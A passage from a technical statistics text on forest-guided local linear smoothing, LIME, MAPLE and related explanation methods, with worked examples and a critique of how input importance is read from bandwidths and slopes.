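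Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Local Linear Forests*, dealt with the variance differently, by adding a ridge penalty, $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, which pulls the slopes towards zero. With a very large $\lambda$, the slopes vanish and the prediction reverts to the forest's own. When growing the trees, they also fitted a ridge regression to the cases in each node before splitting it, then chose the split that best separated the residuals. The trees therefore no longer use splits to model trends that the final line can capture.

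The effect on the trees is large. Friedberg and colleagues used a standard simulated benchmark, the Friedman function,

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 .$$

An ordinary forest split very often on $x_4$, which has the strongest linear effect. The modified forest rarely split on $x_4$ or $x_5$ and split mostly on the three inputs with curved effects. They noted that Bloniarz and colleagues had reported only about a 5 per cent reduction in mean squared error on this function, and found larger, more systematic gains from their own version. In another simulation with 600 cases, they kept one cubic effect and added linear ones. The ordinary forest's error grew quickly with each addition, and the benefit of the modified splits increased before levelling off.

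These gains are in accuracy. The penalty makes the slopes too small by design, and Friedberg and colleagues say they have not yet explored the slopes as estimates in their own right. A forest grown with modified splits is also a new predictor, so it cannot serve as a surrogate for a forest already trained and in use.

### From forest weights to a bandwidth matrix

Verdinelli and Wasserman's forest-guided smoothing starts from an existing forest and does not change its algorithm. It also fits outcomes, but only after converting the forest's weights into a bandwidth matrix and discarding the weights.

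The procedure begins by splitting the data in two. The first half trains an ordinary random forest. For any query $x$, the forest's weights on the cases in that half give the matrix

$$H_x = \Bigl(\sum_i s_i(x)\,(x_i - x)(x_i - x)^T\Bigr)^{1/2} .$$

The matrix in brackets has weighted averages of squared displacements from the query on its diagonal and weighted averages of products of displacements off the diagonal. The square root turns squared distances back into distances. If the forest gives weight to cases across a wide range of one input and a narrow range of another, $H_x$ is long in the first direction and short in the second.

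With one input, the matrix is a single number. In the four-case forest, the squared distances of the first three cases from the query at 2.2 are 1.44, 0.04 and 0.64. Their weighted mean is about 0.72, and its square root, 0.85, is the bandwidth. About 0.52 of the 0.72 is the weighted variance of the cases around their weighted mean, 1.75. The other 0.20 is the squared distance from that mean to the query. A lopsided neighbourhood therefore produces a wider kernel, though the kernel is symmetric.

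The formula printed in *Forest Guided Smoothing* has an extra factor of $1/n$ in front of the sum. Since the weights already sum to one, this factor divides every bandwidth by $\sqrt{n}$. It would halve the bandwidth in the four-case example from 0.85 to 0.43, and with 500 cases it would divide each bandwidth by about 22. In a simulation with 500 cases in a five-dimensional cube, a kernel that small would almost always contain no cases. But Verdinelli and Wasserman show kernels at the default scale that follow the forest weights closely, so their calculations probably left the factor out. A reader who uses the printed formula can correct for the factor by multiplying the matrix by $\sqrt{n}$.

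The next step is to vary the resolution $h$, which gives a family of matrices $hH_x$. At $h=1$ the kernel has the same scale as the forest's weights. The last step is to fit a local linear regression to the second half of the data, using kernel scores computed from $hH_x$.

To keep the arithmetic short, the second half holds the same four cases as the first. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.85 then gives a prediction of 4.59 and a slope of 2.57, compared with 4.40 and 2.00 for SILO. The whole difference comes from the case at 4. The forest gave that case no weight, but the Gaussian's elliptical neighbourhood cannot reproduce the sharp edges of a set of leaves. The kernel never reaches zero, so it gives the case about 5 per cent of the total score.

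In exchange, the method lets the user choose the scale $h$, which can take any positive value, whereas raw forest weights have a single scale set by where the trees stopped growing. The smoother is also linear in the outcomes of the second half, so the textbook variance formula, which fails for ordinary forests, applies with $H_x$ held fixed.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also mention choosing the matrix by searching for the $H_x$ whose kernel is closest to the forest weights. They preferred the direct formula for its simplicity and found that it worked well. Neither version suits data with many inputs without modification. When the weighted cases do not vary in every direction, $H_x$ has no inverse and needs regularisation, which they left for later work.

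### Correcting the bias and building intervals

A confidence interval for the true function has to account for bias as well as noise. For a smooth function, the bias of a local linear fit grows roughly as the square of the bandwidth $h$, so we can estimate it from fits at several bandwidths. Suppose a smoother predicts 10.4 at $h=1$ and 11.6 at $h=2$. If the prediction equals the truth plus $ch^2$, subtracting the two predictions gives $3c = 1.2$, so $c = 0.4$ and the corrected value is 10.0.

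Verdinelli and Wasserman do this with many resolutions at once. They regress the predictions on powers of $h$, from $h^2$ up to some $h^t$, and take the intercept as the corrected prediction. David Ruppert developed this way of estimating bias in 1997, and statisticians also call it the generalised jackknife. The corrected prediction is still a weighted sum of outcomes, so its variance follows from its weights. In the two-resolution example, the corrected prediction equals 4/3 of the first prediction minus 1/3 of the second. The correction removes bias by extrapolating, which usually adds variance.

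The intervals also need an estimate of the noise. Verdinelli and Wasserman train a second forest on the squared residuals of the first. Because this sometimes underestimates the noise, they multiply the estimated standard deviation by 1.5 by default.

Two simulations, each with five inputs and 500 cases, tested 90 per cent intervals at ten random points. The first used the Friedman function with a noise standard deviation of 1. The second used a sum of two S-shaped curves in $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a noise standard deviation of 5. Coverage ranged from 84 to 92 per cent in the first simulation, with an average of about 87 per cent, and from 84 to 94 per cent in the second, with an average of about 90 per cent.

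These results are encouraging, but Verdinelli and Wasserman chose the resolutions, from 1 to 5 in one simulation and from 1 to 30 in the other, to achieve good coverage and length. A user with real data cannot do that because the true function is unknown. For practical use, they suggest a range from 0.1 to 10, which they expect to reduce the bias but not necessarily eliminate it. Choosing the best set of resolutions is an unsolved problem.

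The second reservation is the length of the intervals. For the S-shaped curves, the intervals were between 9 and 11 units long, while the function only ranges from about 0 to 15. Friedberg and colleagues tested the same function with the same noise and number of cases. Their 95 per cent intervals averaged about 3.5 units and covered the true value 89 per cent of the time. The two experiments evaluated different points, but the difference in length is too large to support Verdinelli and Wasserman's description of the lengths as close.

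Verdinelli and Wasserman proved that the intervals reach their nominal coverage in large samples under the following conditions and some technical ones. The true function must have continuous derivatives up to order $t$, where $t$ is at least 2, and the bias must follow the assumed powers of $h$. The density of cases and the noise variance must be positive at the query, and the noise estimate must converge to its true value. The bandwidth matrices must shrink as the data grow, each behaving like a fixed matrix times a number that tends to zero. The result holds for whatever matrices the first half of the data produced, so the randomness of the forest does not invalidate it.

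Nobody has shown that the matrices from an ordinary forest shrink in this way. They don't shrink in the directions of irrelevant inputs, because a good forest keeps its neighbourhoods wide there however much data it has. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that this does no harm, because the function is flat in those directions and a wide kernel adds no bias. One of their one-dimensional tests used a step function, which breaks the smoothness condition at the jump, and they report that coverage reached its nominal 95 per cent there too.

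Friedberg and colleagues put most of their conditions on the forest instead. Each tree must use one subsample to choose splits and another for estimation, and every split must leave a minimum share of cases on each side. Most forests already in use don't meet these conditions. Forest-guided smoothing works with any forest, but it assumes more about the function and the bandwidths.

### LIME

The best-known output fit is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It requires nothing from the black box except outputs, so the same procedure works for a forest, a neural network or anything else. To explain a prediction at $x$, it solves

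$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $g$ is a simple model, in practice a linear one. The sum runs over altered copies $z$ of the input, and $z'$ is a simplified description of each copy as a string of zeros and ones. Each digit records whether a certain word is still present in a text, or whether a patch of an image is visible or greyed out. The kernel $\pi_x$, with width $\sigma$, gives more weight to copies close to the original under a distance $D$. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, for example by allowing at most ten words.

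Apart from that penalty, LIME is a local linear regression that uses the black box's outputs in place of the outcomes. Its coefficients are weighted sums of those outputs. They do not show how much any training case contributed, because LIME never uses the training outcomes.

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why someone might want to describe the predictor rather than the data. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. LIME showed that one of the classifier's predictions rested on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same quirk, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

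Ribeiro and colleagues also state two limits. A simplified description may leave out what matters. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of visible patches can explain the label. Also, if the black box is strongly nonlinear even near $x$, no linear model will be faithful to it. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation.

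### What LIME's coefficients measure

For tables of numbers, the standard LIME software divides each variable into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. It draws new points from all the bins and records, for each variable, whether the new value falls in the same bin as the query's value. The linear model uses only these yes-or-no records, so each coefficient compares being in the query's bin with being outside it, rather than measuring a slope.

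Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients for a linear black box, $f(x) = a^Tx + b$, when the samples follow a Gaussian distribution and the kernel uses ordinary distance. After some rearrangement, their formula gives

$$\beta_j = a_j \times \bigl(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ inside the bin} - \text{mean of } x_j \text{ outside it}\bigr),$$

where both means use the kernel weights. This is good news in part, because each coefficient is proportional to the true slope $a_j$, and an input that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise.

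The factor in brackets causes the problem because it depends on the kernel width and the query's position in its bin. In one experiment, the black box was $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight other inputs had no effect. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for the two active inputs were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared while the first remained.

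An input's coefficient is zero when its weighted means inside and outside the bin are equal. With a narrow kernel, the weighted samples centre on the query, and as the kernel widens, their centre moves towards the mean of the data. If the midpoint of the bin lies between the query and that mean, the centre reaches the midpoint at some width, where the coefficient is exactly zero. Suppose an input follows a standard normal distribution and the query is at 0.5, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. The coefficient is then zero at a width of about 0.69, however steep the slope. At smaller widths, it has the opposite sign to the slope because most of the nearby samples outside the bin lie above the bin.

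With a very wide kernel, the surrogate is effectively a single linear model of the whole function. A very narrow kernel puts almost no weight on samples outside the query's bins, so the records barely vary and the fit becomes a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing a width in between. They also proved that the surrogate's output at the query generally differs from the black box's, even when the black box is linear, because the bins discard the query's exact position.

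Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, extended the analysis to the software's default settings and to nonlinear models. By default, a sample's weight depends only on how many of its inputs fall outside the query's bins. A value just outside a bin counts the same as one at the far end of the data, so the weights are only coarsely local. Coefficients can still cancel out at certain widths. They also showed that the explanation is linear in the black box, so LIME's explanation of a forest is, apart from sampling noise, the average of its explanations of the trees.

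This scheme works badly for trees because every query in the same set of bins gets the same explanation. For example, the single tree that splits the four cases at 3.5 predicts 4 at an input of 3.4 and 12 at 3.6. If one of LIME's bins runs from 3 to 4, the two explanations are identical. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that LIME produces misleading artefacts for models of this type, which include random forests.

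Removing the bins solves only part of the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a 2021 result by Agarwal and colleagues that LIME without bins comes close to gradient-based methods. A forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so narrow fits have no slope and the slope of wider fits depends on the width, as the table at the start of this section shows. Text needs no bins, since a word is either present or absent, and its explanations seem less sensitive to kernel width. In experiments with linear models, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening the kernel barely changed the explanations, although the paper's theoretical predictions became unreliable at small widths.

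### MAPLE

MAPLE, a method by Plumb and colleagues, combines SILO's forest weights with the selection of inputs described earlier. As a predictor, it trains on the observed outcomes. To explain a black box, it trains on the black box's output for each training case instead, with the procedure otherwise unchanged. The neighbourhoods then follow changes in the black box's outputs, and the fit uses inputs from real cases, whereas LIME generates artificial ones.

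To compare the fidelity of explanations, Plumb and colleagues drew new inputs from a Gaussian distribution around each query and measured how well the explanation made at the query predicted the black box's outputs at those inputs. Testing only at the query would give a perfect score to a trivial explanation, a constant equal to the black box's output there, which doesn't show how the output depends on the inputs.

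Their black box was a support vector regression, a smooth kernel-based predictor, which they trained on the eight datasets mentioned earlier. They scaled the inputs to a standard deviation of one and drew new inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1. MAPLE had lower error than LIME on seven datasets, though the gap was small on two of them. On housing prices, MAPLE's error was 0.206 and LIME's was 0.366. LIME had lower error on the eighth dataset, which concerns crime, but the difference was not statistically significant.

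The ranking changed when Plumb and colleagues widened the test to 0.25. MAPLE did significantly better on four datasets, and LIME did significantly better on the three with the most inputs (70 to 103). They consider 0.25 too wide for a local explanation with so many inputs, because a random point then lies far from the query in at least some directions. That argument is fair, but which method is more faithful still depends on a distance that the user has to choose.

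Forest neighbourhoods also make a slope of zero ambiguous. If a function jumps, most trees split near the jump, so a query's neighbourhood stays on its side of the jump and the local line is flat. The input may therefore matter a lot and still have a slope of zero at almost every query. Plumb and colleagues suggest checking whether the neighbourhood is off-centre relative to the query. In simulations with 200 cases, they identified the 20 training cases with the most weight at each point along the relevant input. For a linear function, those cases were centred on the query and moved smoothly with it, whereas for a step function they were off-centre and the set changed abruptly when the query crossed a step.

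### Building the local line into the predictor

Coscrato and colleagues avoid the surrogate altogether. Their neural local smoother is a network whose outputs are the coefficients of a linear formula:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{j} \theta_j(x)\,x_j .$$

The network learns all the coefficients together by fitting the observed outcomes. Each prediction then comes with its own coefficients, and there is no second model whose output could differ from the network's.

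Perfect fidelity does not make the coefficients meaningful. Coscrato and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same predictions, and that a single $\theta_j$ could produce the whole prediction while the others stay at zero. Even with one input, the coefficient need not be the slope. For example, $\sin x$ fits the formula with $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_1(x) = \sin(x)/x$. At the peak at $x = \pi/2$, the slope is zero but this coefficient is about 0.64.

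Penalizing how quickly the coefficients change with $x$ reduces the problem. If the coefficients hardly vary around the query, each one is close to the true slope there. The penalty strength $\lambda$ plays a role similar to a kernel's width. When $\lambda$ is zero, the coefficients can vary freely, and as $\lambda$ grows, the model approaches ordinary least squares.

The main accuracy tests set $\lambda$ to zero, which gives the version whose coefficients are hardest to interpret. The neural local smoother had a lower mean squared error than an ordinary neural network on all four datasets. Random forests beat it on three of them, though only narrowly on Boston house prices. Coscrato and colleagues also tested the penalised version on the Boston data, raising $\lambda$ step by step. The test error was lowest at 5 and showed no large increase up to 50, so on that dataset, at least, the coefficients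 became much smoother with little loss of accuracy.

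## Reading which inputs matter from bandwidths and slopes

At a query point $x$, a forest-guided smoother gives each input a bandwidth from the forest's weights and a slope from the local line. A narrow bandwidth means that the forest gave weight mainly to cases with similar values of that input, so it separated different values of the input near $x$. A large slope means that the fitted prediction changes when the input changes. Verdinelli and Wasserman treat both as signs that an input matters. The two signs agree in easy cases, but in other cases either one or both can fail.

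### Effective bandwidths and the average kernel

With a Gaussian kernel, cases of equal score lie on an ellipse around the query. The effective bandwidth of input $j$ is the distance from the query to the edge of the ellipse along that input's axis:

$$\Delta_j(x) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{(H_x^{-2})_{jj}}} .$$

The constant $c$ sets which ellipse to measure and is the same for every input. If $H_x$ is diagonal, $\Delta_j$ is $c$ times the $j$-th diagonal entry. Verdinelli and Wasserman's printed formula has $H_x^{-1}$ instead of $H_x^{-2}$, as if the matrix held squared bandwidths. For a diagonal matrix, their version preserves the order of the inputs but takes the square root of each bandwidth, so a ninefold difference between bandwidths appears threefold.

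Bandwidths also depend on where the query lies, because $H_x$ measures how far the weighted cases are from the query rather than from each other. Suppose a forest ignores an input whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The input's bandwidth is 0.29 for a query at 0.5 and 0.58 for a query at 0 or 1, although the forest treats the input the same way at all three points. Comparing inputs is therefore safer at queries near the middle of the data, or with bandwidths averaged over many queries.

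Verdinelli and Wasserman summarise all the bandwidth matrices with a Wasserstein barycentre, which is a kind of average kernel. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, and the barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to all the kernels. For one input and Gaussian kernels, the barycentre's bandwidth is the average of the kernels' bandwidths. If half the queries have a bandwidth of 0.1 and half have 0.3, the barycentre is a Gaussian with a bandwidth of 0.2. Averaging the heights of the two curves would give a sharp peak with long tails, which resembles neither kernel.

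The Fréchet variance is the average squared distance from the kernels to the barycentre. In the same example it is 0.01, because each bandwidth is 0.1 from the average. A value of zero means the smoother uses the same kernel everywhere. Some variation comes only from where the queries are, as with the ignored input, so a positive value does not prove that the forest adapted to the function.

### Slopes at several resolutions

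The smoother's local slopes are weighted sums of the outcomes, just as its predictions are, so they come with standard errors. If $\ell_{ij}(x)$ is the weight of case $i$ in the slope of input $j$, then

$$\hat\beta_j(x) = \sum_i \ell_{ij}(x)\,y_i, \qquad \mathrm{se}_j(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \hat\sigma^2(x_i)\,\ell_{ij}(x)^2} ,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2(x_i)$ is the estimated noise variance at case $i$. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the slope plus or minus a multiple of its standard error a variability interval. It accounts for noise but not for bias, so it describes the slope that the smoother would fit on average at that resolution, which may differ from the derivative of the true function.

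They recommend computing the slopes at several values of $h$ because no single value suits every purpose. When $h$ is small, the smoother follows the function closely but the slopes are noisy. With $d$ inputs, the variance of a slope grows like $1/h^{d+2}$ as $h$ shrinks, compared with $1/h^d$ for a prediction. The slope's variance grows faster because a slope is a difference in outcomes divided by a distance proportional to $h$. With five inputs and a kernel much narrower than the range of the data, halving $h$ multiplies the variance of each slope by 128 and its standard error by about 11.

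### A simulation with two relevant inputs

Verdinelli and Wasserman tested both readings on the sum of two S-shaped curves that they had used for confidence intervals, with 500 cases and a noise standard deviation of 5. The function is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{10}{1+e^{-10(x_1-0.5)}} + \frac{5}{1+e^{-10(x_2-0.5)}} ,$$

and three further inputs have no effect. All five are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

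The effective bandwidths were smaller for $x_1$ and $x_2$ than for the other three inputs, and the barycentre showed the same pattern. Its off-diagonal entries were small, so the typical kernel was roughly aligned with the input axes. Verdinelli and Wasserman take the Fréchet variance of 0.019 as a sign that the bandwidth matrix varied little across the input space.

The slopes were uninformative at $h=0.1$ and $h=0.5$. In five dimensions, a kernel with $h=0.1$ covers a hundred-thousandth of the volume of one with $h=1$, so practically no cases remain to determine the six coefficients of a local plane. At $h=1$ and $h=2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ clearly stood out by their slopes. At the centre of the input space, the variability intervals for these two inputs excluded zero at the larger resolutions, while those for $x_3$ and $x_4$ included zero at every resolution.

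The slopes are also easiest to detect at the centre, where their true values are 25 for $x_1$ and 12.5 for $x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.1$, the slope for $x_1$ is only about 1.8. The test was also favourable because the inputs were independent and on the same scale, and the outcome always increased with each relevant input.

### Covid-19 deaths in US counties

Their second example predicts average daily deaths from Covid-19 in US counties over the first 12 days of December 2020. The seven inputs are averages over the preceding two months. Verdinelli and Wasserman took logarithms of all the variables and scaled each input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. These are the local slopes for New York County:

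| Input | Slope | Standard error | Slope divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Covid-like symptoms | −0.026 | 0.057 | −0.5 |
| Doctor visits for Covid-like symptoms | −0.042 | 0.034 | −1.2 |
| New cases | −0.012 | 0.044 | −0.3 |
| People staying home | 0.148 | 0.056 | 2.6 |
| People wearing masks | −0.016 | 0.042 | −0.4 |
| Hospital admissions with Covid-19 | 0.003 | 0.058 | 0.1 |
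| Previous deaths | 0.128 | 0.082 | 1.6 |

If the logarithms are natural, the slope of 0.148 means that predicted deaths are about 16 per cent higher when the staying-home input is one standard deviation higher. This is more likely because people stay home more where an outbreak is severe than because staying home causes deaths. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that their analysis is predictive, not causal.

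Across all the counties, at $h=2$, they identify staying home and previous deaths as the two leading inputs, with small bandwidths and large slopes. The barycentre's diagonal entries were also smallest for these two inputs. The evidence for individual counties is weaker. Besides New York, they list slopes for Elkhart County in Indiana, DuPage County in Illinois and Lubbock County in Texas. The slope for previous deaths is positive in all four counties, between 0.107 and 0.211, and the slope for staying home is −0.006 in DuPage. The slope for previous deaths is more than two standard errors from zero only in DuPage, and the slope for staying home only in New York.

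Of the other slopes, only the one for symptoms in DuPage passes the test. It is printed as 0.62 with a standard error of 0.077, but the 0.62 may be a misprint for 0.062, since every other slope in the tables has three decimal places. Even if all 28 true slopes were zero, we would expect one or two to pass by chance.

The Fréchet variance for the Covid-19 data was 0.817, and Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the bandwidth matrix varied quite a bit between counties. That variance is 43 times the one from the simulation, partly because the simulated inputs have a standard deviation of 0.29 and the Covid-19 inputs have one of 1. Rescaling the simulated inputs to a standard deviation of 1 would raise their Fréchet variance to about 0.07 under the printed formula, and the Covid-19 figure would then be about 12 times as large. If the kernels have the widths that $H_x$ gives them, the rescaled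 variance would be 0.23 and the ratio about 4. The Covid-19 figure also sums variation over seven inputs instead of five.

### What makes a bandwidth narrow

A random forest's settings affect how strongly it narrows its leaves along the relevant inputs. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, simulated 1,000 cases with 50 inputs, of which only the first mattered: the probability of a positive outcome was 0.3 when $x_1$ was negative and 0.7 otherwise. They varied the number of randomly chosen inputs that the forest considers at each split. With 30 candidates, the cases that contributed to a prediction at $x_1=0.5$ lay on the same side of zero as that point, whereas with one candidate they lay on both sides.

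This is because a forest with one candidate per split picks its inputs at random. A balanced tree can separate 1,000 cases with ten successive splits, and the chance that at least one of them uses $x_1$ is only about 18 per cent. The bandwidth of $x_1$ would then be hardly narrower than those of the 49 useless inputs. Yet both forests classified new cases equally well, with the lowest error rate any method could achieve. Good classification accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the bandwidths identify the relevant inputs.

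Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian smoothing method, often learns a separate length-scale for each input, which acts as a bandwidth. In an example with 120 cases in *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), the relevant input had a length-scale of about 1.7 and the irrelevant one about 140. But a length-scale measures how quickly the function bends along an input, not how much the input contributes to predictions. In a simulation in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015), all the inputs were equally relevant, but those with nearly linear effects appeared far less important than the others.

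*Rodeo* (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2008) chooses bandwidths for local linear regression in a way that also tends to pick out inputs with curved effects. It starts with a wide bandwidth for every input, then calculates how much the prediction at $x$ would change if one input's bandwidth shrank slightly. If the change exceeds what noise would produce, the method shrinks that bandwidth and repeats the test; otherwise it fixes the bandwidth at its current value. A local line fits a straight trend equally well at any bandwidth, so the bandwidth of an input with a linear effect tends to stay wide.

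The rodeo can leave the bandwidth of an input wide when its effect is linear, as an example from Berwin Turlach shows. The example uses the function $(x_1 - 0.5)^2 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ and five further inputs that have no effect. After a linear fit was subtracted, the rodeo shrank the bandwidth of $x_1$ most and did not shrink those of the four linear inputs. Forest bandwidths do narrow for linear inputs, because a tree has to split repeatedly to approximate a straight trend with small steps. A wide bandwidth from the rodeo can therefore belong to an input with a strong linear effect, whereas a wide bandwidth from a forest usually means that the trees rarely split on the input.

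### Hard cases

Five simple examples show where the two readings fail and how much a second resolution helps. The table gives results from local linear fits with a Gaussian kernel on evenly spread, noise-free data. The last row instead compares standard errors for noisy data.

| Case and quantity | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of a parabola: slope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom of a parabola: prediction (truth 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
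| Step two bandwidths away: slope | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Product at (0, 0): both slopes and prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product at (0.5, 0): slope of the second input (truth 0.5) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Two inputs with correlation 0.99: standard error of each slope, relative to no correlation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The parabola is $20(x-0.5)^2$, one of the terms in the Friedman function. Its slope is zero at $x=0.5$, although the term adds 5 to the outcome at either end of the range. The zero slope correctly describes the effect of small changes but is misleading as a measure of importance. The bandwidth is a somewhat better measure, although it is least informative at $x=0.5$. A tree with three leaves splits the curve at about 0.15 and 0.83, which gives a bandwidth of 0.20 at $x=0.5$, compared with 0.29 for an ignored input at the same position. At $x=0.9$, where the curve is steep, the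 bandwidth is only 0.05.

Using a second resolution changes the prediction at the bottom but not the slope there. For the deeper forest in the table, with a bandwidth of 0.05, doubling $h$ quadruples the prediction's error. This growth shows that the function is curved, but it doesn't show which input the curvature is along, because $h$ widens all the bandwidths together. Varying one bandwidth at a time, as the rodeo does, would identify the input. The slopes at neighbouring queries, −4 at 0.4 and 4 at 0.6, would also identify it.

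As with MAPLE, the slope is zero on both sides of a step, so the forest's bandwidth is the better guide. Computing the slope at several resolutions helps a great deal here. Suppose the step has height 1 and lies two bandwidths from the query. The slope is nearly zero at $h=0.5$, rises to 0.12 at $h=2$, and falls back to 0.09 at $h=4$. It is largest when the kernel's width equals the distance to the step, so a plot of the slope against $h$ shows roughly how far away the step is.

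Smooth functions that level off cause the same problem, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls saturation. The paper's numbers match the function $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 as the input moves from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. The paper solves this by averaging the slopes along the path from 0 to 1. Widening $h$ has a similar but cruder effect.

It is harder to detect that both inputs matter in the product $x_1x_2$, with each input between −1 and 1. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, and $h$ is uninformative because the prediction is correct at every resolution. The bandwidths may not help either, because the average outcome is zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$. A first split on either input therefore doesn't make the outcomes more uniform, and a tree tends to split on other inputs instead.

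In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) compared random forests with interaction forests, which can split on two inputs at once. Their data had six inputs, each between 0 and 1. The true function was the sum of four inputs plus 10 times the product of the other two, after subtracting 0.5 from each of the two. With 500 cases and tuned settings, the mean squared error was 0.518 for the random forest and 0.151 for the interaction forest. A predictor that missed the product but got everything else right would have an error of 0.694. Even with a million cases, the random forest had a larger error than the interaction forest had with 5,000.

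*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a related limit for learning the product of two inputs when every input is either 1 or −1. With $n$ cases and $d$ inputs, the chance that a greedy tree splits on either relevant input on the path to a given query is at most $2(\log_2 n + 2)/(d-1)$. For 1,000 cases and 1,000 inputs, this is about 2.4 per cent. For 1,000 cases and 20 inputs, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds one.

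Moving the query to (0.5, 0) makes the second input's true slope 0.5. But a forest that uses neither input gives both wide bandwidths, and at $h=1$ the fitted slope is only 0.22. The fitted slope equals the kernel-weighted average of $x_1$, which is closer to zero when the kernel is wide. Reducing $h$ to 0.5 raises the slope to 0.43 but more than doubles its standard error, even with only two inputs.

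Bandwidths are also misleading when two inputs are nearly identical. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the ellipse around the cases is long, thin and diagonal. From its center, it extends along either axis only a seventh as far as the cases actually spread. Both effective bandwidths are therefore narrow even if the forest ignores both inputs. The diagonal entries of $H_x^2$ avoid this error because they measure the weighted spread along each input without regard to the other.

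Correlation between inputs can also lead the forest itself to split on irrelevant ones. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) simulates an outcome equal to $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, with three other inputs that have no effect. The two relevant inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.8. The three irrelevant inputs score higher than the relevant ones on a standard importance measure, which adds up how much the splits on each input reduce the variance of the outcomes. Each irrelevant input has a covariance of 1.6 with the outcome, compared with 1.5 for each relevant one, so a split on an irrelevant input looks better at first. The paper reduces the problem by reweighting the cases at each split so that the candidate input is nearly uncorrelated with the others.

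In such cases, the slopes' standard errors at least make the problem visible. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) notes that correlation between inputs does not affect the value of a regression coefficient but does affect the width of its confidence interval. With a correlation of 0.99, each slope's standard error is about seven times what it would be without correlation. Changing $h$ does not help because it leaves the shape of the ellipse unchanged. However, the sum of the two slopes has about the same standard error as a single slope without correlation, so the data can show that the pair matters without showing which input does. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) concludes that an input's importance is not estimable when the correlation is perfect.

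The last problem is that both bandwidths and slopes depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose that, for a courier's deliveries, the bandwidths are 2 km for distance and 10 kg for parcel weight, and the slopes are 3 minutes per kilometre and 0.1 minutes per kilogram. Distance seems more important on both measures. If the courier records distance in metres, its bandwidth becomes 2,000 and its slope 0.003, and parcel weight seems more important on both. The forest's predictions are the same in either unit, and changing $h$ cannot correct the comparison because it multiplies all the bandwidths by the same factor.

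Dividing each bandwidth by its input's standard deviation, and multiplying each slope by the same number, removes the effect of units. If the standard deviations are 4 km and 10 kg, the bandwidths become 0.5 and 1, and the slopes become 12 minutes and 1 minute. Scaling the inputs in advance, as Verdinelli and Wasserman did for the Covid-19 data, has the same effect. Scaling doesn't remove the choice between using an input and using its logarithm. That choice hardly affects where a forest can divide the cases, but it does affect bandwidths and slopes.

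### When recovery is guaranteed

Lafferty and Wasserman proved that the rodeo's bandwidths identify the relevant inputs under certain conditions. As the sample size $n$ grows, the probability approaches one that every irrelevant input keeps its starting bandwidth, while the bandwidths of the $r$ relevant inputs shrink to about $n^{-1/(4+r)}$. The theorem requires inputs spread evenly and independently over a unit cube, a smooth function, and a total number of inputs that grows only very slowly with $n$. The function must also curve at the query along every relevant input, which excludes straight trends. Verdinelli and Wasserman do not prove a similar result for narrow forest bandwidths or large slopes.

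Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, prove a result for forests, using the trees' paths instead of bandwidths or slopes. They assume that the true function is a sum of threshold rules:

$$\mu(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_1(x) + \dots + \beta_J R_J(x) .$$

Each rule $R_j(x)$ equals 1 if all the inputs it involves lie on given sides of their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. For example, a delivery might take 10 minutes, plus 8 more if the route is longer than 5 km and the parcel is heavier than 15 kg. Both inputs are locally important for a 20 kg parcel going 7 km, because both conditions hold. Each input also gets a sign, which here shows that high values drive the prediction.

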